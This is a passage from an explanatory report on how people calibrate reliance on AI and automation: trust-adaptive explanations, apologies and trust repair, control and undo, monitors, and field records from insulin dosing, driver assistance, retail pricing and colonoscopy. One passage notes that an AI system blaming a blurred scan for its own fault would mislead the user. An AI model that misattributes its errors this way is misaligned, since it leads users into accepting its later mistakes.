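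### When the outcome misleads

Feedback helps people judge advice only if the outcome reflects how good the advice was, but in many jobs it also reflects how well they carried the advice out. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, studied this in a game where players run a virtual kitchen and try to fill burger orders in as few steps as possible. Partway through, the chef leaves. An algorithm that has analysed earlier games then advises players to have the server cook twice, which sounds wrong because the server is a slow cook.

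In an earlier experiment by Bastani and others with 1,011 players, 19% of those who received the tip reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups. But only 24% to 48% of players followed it, while 83% to 88% followed a weaker tip that earlier players had suggested, to have the server cook once.

Lee and Sinchaisri compared what 247 players wrote about the algorithm's tip with their results. One player tried the tip in the first round, needed 41 steps and decided it was bad. That player went back to having the server cook once and took 38 steps in each of the remaining three rounds, when the best possible result was 34. Another player ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps in each, then followed it and finished in 34 steps in each of the next two. Both received accurate feedback after every round, but the first player blamed the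 tip for a bad result that came from following it badly, and never tried it again to find out that it worked. A manager who gives an AI system a vague instruction and gets a useless letter back can easily make the same mistake.

### Telling right advice from wrong

People can remain bad at choosing which advice to accept even when feedback is complete and reflects only the quality of the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave participants 30 problems each. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

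The trust that people reported after one problem predicted their mistakes on the next. In cases where a doctor and the AI had disagreed, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because a doctor who knows less may both trust the AI more and miss more of its errors. The paper reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but these use the average at each level of trust, which hides the differences between individuals.

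Working alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time and the AI 71%, so the doctors could gain from its advice only by following it in the right cases. The AI's stated confidence could help them choose those cases because it was accurate. For example, about 90% of the diagnoses it gave with 90% confidence were right.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to make people think harder when their trust was likely to mislead them. When someone's trust fell below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When it rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. At low trust, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. At high trust, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

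Explanations generally helped less when participants saw them on every problem than when they saw them on only some. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made worse decisions than doctors who saw none. Lay people with high trust accepted fewer wrong answers when they had to wait ten seconds before deciding. When trust was low, a message claiming that the AI was thinking made no clear difference, perhaps because it gave people nothing to consider.

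The researchers repeated the test of explanations with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. When trust was high, people switched to 42.4% of the model's wrong answers if it gave reasons for doubt, compared with 56.4% if it didn't. When trust was low, they rejected 44.4% of its correct answers if it explained them, compared with 65.1% if it didn't.

The evidence for these gains is limited because each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the main comparisons cover only the decisions that people made while their trust was low or high. Explanations can change trust, so the decisions being compared may differ between groups in other ways. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. Participants reported theirs after every problem, which few people would put up with at work. When the researchers instead tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, their best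 estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported.

What people already know about a question also affects whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four of their experiments and estimated that participants who were 50% sure of their own answer were only about 1 percentage point more likely to adopt the model's answer when it was true than when it was false. For participants who were 90% sure, the gap was about 17 points. Feedback on earlier questions can teach people to follow a good adviser more often than a bad one, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to catch the good adviser's next mistake. People often turn to AI systems because they are unsure of the answer, which is when they are least able to catch mistakes.

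## Experiments on regaining trust after a failure

People who have seen an AI system fail sometimes return to it. Trust repair is anything a developer, an employer or the system itself does after a failure to restore trust or reliance. Users may return because the system performs well again, apologises or explains itself, or because they gain more control over its output. Developers can also reduce the harm from errors, for example with an undo function, a spending limit or a monitor.

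### When more reliance is an improvement

Higher trust can leave the user worse off, yet researchers often count a repair as successful if trust rises again. Suppose the office manager again judges 70 of 100 invoices correctly on her own and disagrees with the AI system on 40 of them. After a bad error, she switches to the system's answer in only 40% of the disagreements, and she is no more likely to switch when the system is right than when it is wrong. After an apology, she switches in 80% of them. The table shows the results for a good system and a poor one.

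| | System right on 80 of 100 | System right on 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 45 |
| Only the system right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the manager right | 15 | 25 |
| Her correct decisions before the apology | 74 | 66 |
| Her correct decisions after the apology | 78 | 62 |

Warranted reliance is the amount that the system's accuracy justifies, given how well the user would do alone. The apology raises her reliance equally in both columns, but it doesn't help her tell good advice from bad in either. The increase helps with the better system because she had been relying on it too little. She was already relying too much on the poorer system, so there the apology makes her calibration worse.

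Srinivasan and Thomason, whose short explanations helped doctors and lay people when their trust was low, predicted in advance that the explanations would reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance, so that final accuracy would rise. This is a suitable test, but many studies of trust repair can't apply it because they only measure how people say they feel about the system. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026), for example, describes an online experiment in which a robot makes an error while sorting boxes and then apologises, with or without a joke. All its measures are seven-point questionnaire scales, including one for whether people intend to use the robot again.

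### Renewed good performance

Good results after a failure are evidence that the failure was unusual. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, an estimate that started at p returns to p after one failure and p / (1 − p) successes. A manager who expected 80% success needs four successes, and one who expected 95% needs 19. High expectations make recovery slow, especially if she now gives the system only one invoice a week. How firmly she held her expectation makes no difference, because a firm estimate falls less after the failure but also rises more slowly afterwards.

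Trust can also return while a system keeps failing. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied ten people at a university who lay in a hospital bed while a robot wiped shaving cream off their leg. Another robot fed them with a spoon. Each robot made nine attempts. The first three always went well, and the researchers built three errors into the other six. The bathing robot might stop too early, slide off the leg, or press its arm down on the leg until an experimenter stopped it. After every third attempt, participants answered seven questions about the robot, such as whether it performed reliably.

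Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability and competence fell when the errors began, then nearly returned to their starting level while the errors continued. Ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed low. A learner using the Beta-Bernoulli rule and the manager's usual starting expectation (80%, weighted as ten observed tasks) would have estimated the success rate at 85% after three attempts and 74% after nine. Her estimate would have fallen between the sixth and ninth attempts however the errors were spread, so the robot's success rate does not explain the rebound in the bathing robot's ratings.

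Wald and colleagues say the cause is unclear. One of their suggestions is that people found the bathing errors less severe than those of the feeding robot, which could tip food onto them or fling it at them. If participants learned that a bathing error did them no harm, they had good reason to worry less about the next one, even though errors were just as likely. But with ten participants, the lack of a significant difference between the first and last ratings is weak evidence of a full recovery.

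The interviews afterwards also differed from the ratings. Only three of nine younger participants said they might buy the bathing robot for an older relative, and four said it was not competent enough to replace a human caregiver. Sixteen of 19 people would consider buying the feeding robot, although the younger participants' trust in it had not recovered. The 19 included nine residents of an independent living facility, whose ratings of the feeding robot did not change significantly after its errors. Only four of the nine mentioned noticing any errors. Participants had no control over what either robot did, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

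People may also forgive an error if they think the system has learned from it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people generally consider algorithms less able to learn from mistakes than humans. In one of their experiments, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would evaluate someone's personality, with a chance to win a $1 bonus if they picked the accurate evaluation. Participants learned nothing about the psychologist's record. What they read about the algorithm depended on their group:

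- Of those who read nothing about its record, 26.7% chose the algorithm.
- Of those who read that it was right 80% of the time, 50.5% chose it.
- Of those who read that it was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year, 66.3% chose it.

The last group may have favored the algorithm because it had become more accurate, rather than because they judged an equally good algorithm more generously. If it handled the same number of cases each month, those figures mean that it was right 90% of the time in the second half of the year. Anyone who worked that out had good reason to prefer it to one that had been right 80% of the time throughout. In a later experiment, the algorithm improved more slowly, from 55% to 65% over about two years. There, the record of learning raised the average preference for an algorithm only from 41 to 48, on a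 scale where 100 meant a complete preference for the algorithm over a human art curator.

Another experiment changed only the algorithm's label. When 200 people could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to an "algorithm", 43.6% left it to the algorithm. When the researchers called it a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7% did. The label doesn't indicate how well the algorithm judges art, so it can raise reliance on a bad system as easily as on a good one. In both experiments, Reich and colleagues paid every participant the bonus whatever they chose, and didn't measure whether those choices led to more accurate answers.

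Their participants also read about the errors and the improvement instead of experiencing them. Reich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Berger and others in which people watched an algorithm get better at forecasting calls to a call centre, which led them to rely on it more. Real users may not notice an improvement so easily. Fewer than a third of the insect experts who saw a classifier go from always wrong to always right said that their trust had risen. A developer who has fixed a fault may therefore need to show users a record of recent results in addition to announcing the fix.

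### Apologies, explanations and promises

An apology expresses regret for an error, a denial puts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives a reason, and a promise commits the system to doing better. They differ in how much a user can learn from them about the next task. If an AI system correctly reports that it misread a handwritten total, a manager can check handwritten invoices more closely and leave the others alone. A bare apology doesn't show her which invoices need attention, so it can only make her more or less willing to rely on the system in general.

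Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined the results of 22 human-robot interaction experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trust repair with no repair. According to the university's report, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect, though statistically significant, was so small that Esterwood calls it "not practically meaningful". If most of the repair messages carried no information about future performance, the participants were right to react so little.

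An average effect close to zero can hide larger effects in particular settings. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed earlier experiments and counted three in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. The results may differ partly because of what people thought caused the failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites research by Sebo and others in which an apology helped when people blamed the error on a lack of competence.

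The findings on blame are hard to reconcile. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that robots that apologised and took the blame did better than those that denied responsibility, and that in some conditions denial was worse than no attempt to repair trust. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. For calibration, it matters whether the explanation is true. If the system misread an invoice because the scan was blurred, the manager should expect it to do better with a clean scan. But if the fault was the system's own, blaming the scan encourages her to accept its next mistake.

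Even a true explanation can cause overreliance, because people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them closely. Srinivasan and Thomason cite this known problem as their reason for offering supporting explanations only when trust was low. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, reports that in theory a genuine apology includes an explanation, but that experiments with people only partly support including one.

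The timing of an explanation may matter too. *When Robots Say No* tested an explanation given while the robot was still violating participants' trust. Among its 38 participants, final trust averaged 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it (p = 0.026). The study is small and, again, measured ratings of trust rather than behaviour. The paper also describes an experiment that did measure behaviour. In a simulated emergency, more people followed a robot out of a building when the attempt to repair trust came during the robot's failure than when it came afterwards. Following the robot was wise only if it could now find the exit. Otherwise, the better-timed repair put more people at risk.

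Verbal attempts to repair trust work less well when failures continue. In *Three Strikes and You are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert studied several failures in a row, each followed by an attempt at repair. *When Robots Say No* reports that none of the strategies brought trust back to its original level, and adds that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* likewise reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. This is a reasonable response, since a third failure is better evidence about a system than a third apology.

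A promise is riskier than an apology because another failure would break it. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of robots whose words and gestures did not match, found significantly lower trust after a broken promise than after a general apology. So if an office system pays a bill twice, promises never to do it again, and then does, it could lose more trust than if it had only apologised. But a broken promise also makes the repeated error harder to overlook, which helps users who can't easily check the system's work.

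### More control over the result

People may tolerate an imperfect system if they can correct the errors they expect it to make. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had earlier named algorithm aversion, tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked people to forecast high-school students' scores on a standardised mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model missed the true score by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then chose between the model's forecasts and their own. They earned more money for smaller errors. In most groups, people who chose the model could change its forecasts to a limited extent.

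| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people) | None | 32% |
| 1 | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 (816 people) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

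The first study also had a group, not shown here, who could use the model's forecasts as they liked. In both studies, people who could change the forecasts made smaller errors than people who could not, because fewer of them fell back on their own judgement. By the standard of warranted reliance, this is an improvement, since the model forecast more accurately than the participants and many of them had been using it too little.

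In these two studies, people were told the model's average error but did not see it fail. In the third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people a method for making ten forecasts, then told them their average error. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. Since everyone could now choose to adjust the model's forecasts, the study does not show how many people would have abandoned a model they couldn't change.

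In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who used them unchanged missed by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who adjusted them freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had randomly decided who was offered limited adjustment and who was offered free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment also did better.

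Limited control thus persuaded people to use a good model without helping them find its mistakes. The same offer could just as easily persuade them to use a bad one. The amount of control hardly mattered to participants, and almost as many chose the model when they could adjust its output by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10. A vendor could therefore increase the use of a poor product by adding a few settings that barely change its output. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people know something the algorithm doesn't. A manager who has just heard that a supplier changed banks should be able to overrule the system completely.

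Letting people adjust a model can also make them more willing to use it unchanged later. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first round. People who could adjust the model also rated it more highly relative to themselves. Having control may have made them more comfortable with it. But the people without control made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they were not reminded of how inaccurate they were, which could explain part of the gap.

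People want control over forecasts made by other people as well as by algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Control may also help people return to an algorithm after an actual error. In *When Algorithms Err*, an early error did significantly more damage than a late one, but not when people had more control over the predictions.

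### Undo, limits and monitoring

An undo function reduces the harm an error does without making the system more accurate, so the user can reasonably delegate more without trusting the system more. Suppose an AI system saves the manager three minutes on each invoice but pays 10 in 100 wrongly, and each wrong payment takes her an hour to fix. Fixing errors then takes an average of six minutes per invoice, more than the system saves her, so she should not let it pay unattended. The table shows how two safeguards would change this.

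| Safeguard | Average cost of errors per invoice | Average time saved or lost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 3 minutes lost |
| An undo function that cuts the repair to 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes saved |
| A monitor that stops two thirds of the wrong payments | 2 minutes | 1 minute saved |

A spending limit works similarly, by preventing the most expensive errors. Undo only helps if somebody notices the error in time. With any of these safeguards, the manager might have good reason to delegate again even if a questionnaire showed no change in her trust. Organisations face a similar choice when they decide how much access to give back to a system after an incident. Direct experiments on undo and limits after an AI failure seem to be rare, but a recent study examined monitoring with the usual roles reversed, where the AI caught a person's errors.

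In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser. For some participants, the adviser failed to notice that a course they wanted was invalid. The adviser worked alone, called on an AI assistant to check the plan, or worked under an AI assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged errors automatically. The error was always caught before the end, so every participant received a valid schedule.

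People whose adviser had made an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. Seeing the assistant correct the error did not raise trust in the assistant. Trust in the adviser fell most when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored automatically, but these differences could be due to chance. With six groups of about 26 people each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of monitoring.

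Kim and colleagues conclude that people keep holding the human adviser responsible, but the asymmetry also has a simpler explanation. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, someone who expects success should lower her estimate much more after one failure than she raises it after one success. Participants who saw the assistant correct the adviser's error had one failure by which to judge the adviser and one success by which to judge the assistant, so a sensible learner would show much the same pattern. The error was also real evidence about the adviser, whether or not a safeguard caught it.

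The monitor should change people's willingness to use the monitored service as a whole. Kim and colleagues asked a slightly different question, whether participants would use the adviser again, and their results on trust in the adviser and the AI as a team were mixed. They relied entirely on questionnaires given after a single conversation. A study of an AI system whose errors a monitor catches would need to let people decide repeatedly how much to delegate to the system, and compare their decisions with the errors the monitor missed.

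A monitor or an update may also fix only part of a system. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) examined work in which the person and the AI are good at different things, so the person must judge when to trust the AI. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the results, trust can spread through a workflow when users can evaluate only some parts of it. If an update fixes the invoice errors that the manager can see, she may therefore also regain trust in contract translations that she can't check, whether or not they have improved.

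## Records of long-term use in medicine, driving and business

Most of the experiments so far lasted no more than two hours, and participants who chose badly lost a small bonus. Records of real use cover weeks or years, and a bad decision can lead to a crash, a dangerous blood sugar level or a large amount of unsold stock. Users can also stop using a system and return to it months later, which few experiments allow.

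Such records have weaknesses too. Users aren't randomly assigned to see early errors, so those who see one may differ from the rest. A patient with unstable blood sugar, for example, will see more mistakes from a dosing algorithm and may also want more help from it. People who abandon a system leave few records, which can make users in general look more forgiving than they are. Records also often show what a user did but not what the right choice would have been.

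### Insulin doses

People who take insulin for diabetes may have to choose a dose several times a day, and can leave some of those choices to an algorithm. In a research talk, *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Wilson Lin used 221,000 dosing decisions to test the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. The records showed the opposite. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase after a mistake of their own.

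On its own, this could be an effect of who stays in the records, since patients who can't forgive an algorithm stop using it. But Lin also ran a controlled laboratory experiment, in which people's reaction to errors favoured humans when they made a single choice, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, and favoured the algorithm when they chose repeatedly, as in the insulin records. So the difference seems to come from repetition more than from the higher stakes of real life. The abstract of the talk gives no number of patients, effect sizes or definition of a mistake, so readers can't judge how large or robust the two patterns are.

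An invented example shows the pattern's effect over time. Suppose the share of doses a patient leaves to the algorithm falls by 2 percentage points after each of its mistakes and rises by 3 after each of her own. If the two err equally often, the share settles at 60%, where the decreases (60 × 2) balance the increases (40 × 3). If she errs twice as often as the algorithm, it settles at 75%, and if the algorithm errs twice as often as she does, it settles at 43%. Her reliance follows the algorithm's quality only loosely, and in all three cases it is higher than if she reacted equally to both kinds of mistake. Unless she can tell which doses the algorithm gets wrong, she would do best if whichever of them errs less set every dose.

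The example also suggests why a bad start might do less lasting harm here than the hot stove effect predicts. A patient who stops using the algorithm no longer sees its successes, but she still sees her own mistakes, and each one gives her a reason to go back to it. An office manager who takes the invoices back from an AI system has the same reason to return only if she notices her own errors.

A high blood sugar reading does not always show whether the algorithm or the patient made a mistake. The dose may have been too small, or the patient may have eaten a larger lunch than she thought. She may then blame the algorithm for her own miscount, much as one player in the burger game blamed a good tip that he had followed badly.

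### Drivers and partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane at a chosen speed and slows it behind other vehicles. It acts without the driver's approval, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has followed drivers for a month at a time to see how their monitoring changes.

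IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on people who used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The change was smaller with adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed and distance but does not steer.

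IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two more month-long studies that IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then ran. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Whether they used the automation a lot or hardly at all, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with it on than with it off.

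Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. The paper *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compares each group's first two weeks with its last two. The 20 people who drove before Volvo changed the attention reminders became more distracted with experience. The nine who drove after the change were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, and that level changed little. The new reminders may not explain this difference, because the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said that his team could not tie the differences between the groups to the software.

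Distraction also does not necessarily indicate overreliance. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and if they mostly use it on long, empty stretches of road, they might be more distracted there even without it. That would explain part of the gap in distraction between automated and manual driving, but it would less easily explain why distraction increased during the month.

The other study recorded how 14 people who were new to partial automation responded to the attention reminders in a Tesla Model 3. Tesla's system, Autopilot, measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a short time, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the alerts grew louder and more insistent until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest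 of the trip.

In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the 14 drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. If both rates are per mile, the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71%.

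In the seconds around each alert, these drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated, so the drop in escalations did not show that they had become more attentive. With only 14 drivers, the exact percentages are uncertain, and one or two people could account for much of the drop. About half of the alerts also came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so an alert was weak evidence of inattention, and some drivers may have learned to treat alerts as a nuisance.

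Drivers received feedback on the reminders every few minutes, but almost none on the danger of looking away. An average driver in the Tesla study covered about 860 miles with Autopilot on. If she met no dangerous failure in that distance, she could be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once every 290 miles or so, which would still be a terrible record. If the true rate were one in 50,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the automation on would have a 79% chance of seeing no failure in the first year, so most such drivers could not tell the system from one that fails every five million miles.

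A driver who looks away 30% of the time will probably be watching the road when the system fails, and will correct the error. She may conclude that the system is less reliable than she thought, or that her habits are safe. Small errors are more common, since IIHS notes that these systems have trouble with many ordinary road features. These errors might keep drivers alert, as an early wrong diagnosis did for students who supervised a simulated spacecraft. But most of the drivers in these studies grew more distracted, perhaps because errors they could correct with a touch of the wheel didn't lead them to expect errors they couldn't correct.

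### Managers who can override the software

Business records show a different problem, in which people keep overriding software that would serve them better. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. Every week during a sale, a country's manager decides which prices to cut and by how much. In 2008, Zara tested software that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue rose 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara gradually introduced the software elsewhere and let managers overrule it, expecting them to follow it voluntarily because their bonuses depended on revenue.

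They did so less than it had hoped. The table shows what managers did with the recommendations in the 2010 winter sale, in countries where Zara owned the stores and in countries where franchisees ran them.

| | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to managers' earlier rule of cutting a price if the stock would not otherwise sell out by the end of the sale. The longer a product was going to take to sell out, the more likely managers were to override the recommendation. The study did not test whether the software's errors made managers less willing to follow it. Low reliance can therefore persist without a bad first experience, because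 people already have a way of doing the job.

The results that managers saw could also make good advice look bad. Suppose that 60 of 100 coats would sell at €40 and all 100 at €20. The software recommends €40, which would bring in €2,400, compared with €2,000 at the lower price. A manager who follows this advice has to explain 40 unsold coats. If she overrides it and charges €20, she sells every coat and sees a success, because she never learns what the higher price would have earned.

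In the summer of 2011, Zara began showing managers a score for the revenue they had earned. Adherence (the share of recommendations that managers followed) didn't change noticeably. A year later, Zara added each manager's own score for the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores, which brought the two groups to a similar level. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the score meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

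Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the comparison between the two kinds of store is only a substitute for a control group. Managers of Zara's own stores had also helped to design the display, and the changes may have affected them too. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Some of that convergence would happen without the new display, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one sale tend to be closer to the average in the next.

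Experience alone seems to have changed less. In the study's simplest statistical model, each earlier sale in which a manager had used the software raised adherence by 1.3 points. At that rate, matching the effect of the new display would take about seven sales, or three and a half years. The 1.3-point estimate is shaky, because it becomes many times larger when the model also allows for differences between countries and sales. Even after both changes, average adherence remained below 70%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80% of their inventory software's recommendations after a year.

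A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two kinds of manager. For each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to, though the evidence for the franchises is weaker. One possible reason is that managers of Zara's own stores worked side by side at headquarters and may have felt a need to prove themselves. An office manager with 200 invoices to process might hand them all to software if she works alone, but do them herself if her colleagues are watching.

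The pilot suggests that the low adherence was a mistake on average, and revenue improved in later sales as adherence rose, though other things may have changed over those years. But in a single case, a manager may know of a holiday or a local trend that the software misses. The records also overstate how much managers relied on the software. They do not show what price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation, and some of the 61% would probably have chosen the same price anyway.

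### The skill needed to catch errors

A user who checks an AI system's work needs to be able to do at least part of it herself. If long use weakens this ability, she could check as often as before and still catch fewer errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

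Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres used AI in colonoscopies on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

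The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. On days with AI in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI may have made up for only half of a loss in the doctors' unaided skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical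 reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the Polish result as an early signal.

A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

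| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they paid little attention to its markings, they had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their ordinary progress over the average of about 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss.

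Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like a habit of attention than a lost ability. The distinction may not matter much to someone who has to check an AI system every day, because she has to catch its errors while the habit lasts.

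Both studies counted what doctors found with the AI switched off, not how often they spotted polyps that the AI had missed. It is reasonable to expect the two abilities to go together, but a doctor may search differently when she knows that the AI is searching too.

### How often errors occur and how soon they show

These cases differ in how much users can learn from errors. The table compares how often errors occur in each setting, when users find out about them and what changed over time.

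| Setting | How often errors occur | When the user finds out | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | Probably often, with several doses a day | Within hours, though the cause may be unclear | Patients forgave the algorithm's mistakes more readily than their own |
| Partial automation | Dangerous failures are rare | At once, if the driver is looking | Distraction increased or was high from the start |
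| Clearance prices | Unknown, because only one price is tried | Revenue appears weekly, but what another price would have earned does not | Many managers kept to their old rule until the display changed |
| Polyp detection | Unknown without a second examination | Perhaps years later, if a cancer develops | Unaided detection fell in one study but not in the other |

Mistakes changed reliance most clearly in the insulin records, where users could see both their own errors and the algorithm's. That fits the experiments in which people learned from an adviser's record only when they received outcome feedback. But the four settings differ in users, stakes and technology, so the comparison can't show that seeing the errors caused the clearer response.

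Rare errors and hidden errors need different remedies. If a car fails once in 50,000 miles, a single driver will see too few failures to learn the rate, but 10,000 drivers who each cover 12,000 miles a year would together see about 2,400, enough to measure it precisely. Someone would have to collect those failures and tell drivers about them. Pooling does not help with polyps that nobody has noticed. To find those, a hospital would need a second doctor to examine some of the same patients or review recordings of the examinations, just as an accountant might recheck a random sample of paid invoices. Coding agents make some errors that are obvious within seconds, such as a crash, and others that may stay hidden for months, such as a security hole, which makes records of the permissions people give them harder to interpret.

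## How users of coding agents widen permissions

Many coding agents ask permission before riskier steps, and the user can approve one step, allow a whole class of steps or turn the questions off. Companies that run these agents can log each choice and see how the permissions users grant change over hundreds of sessions. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic and concern its own agent, Claude Code.

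### One command, a class of commands or everything

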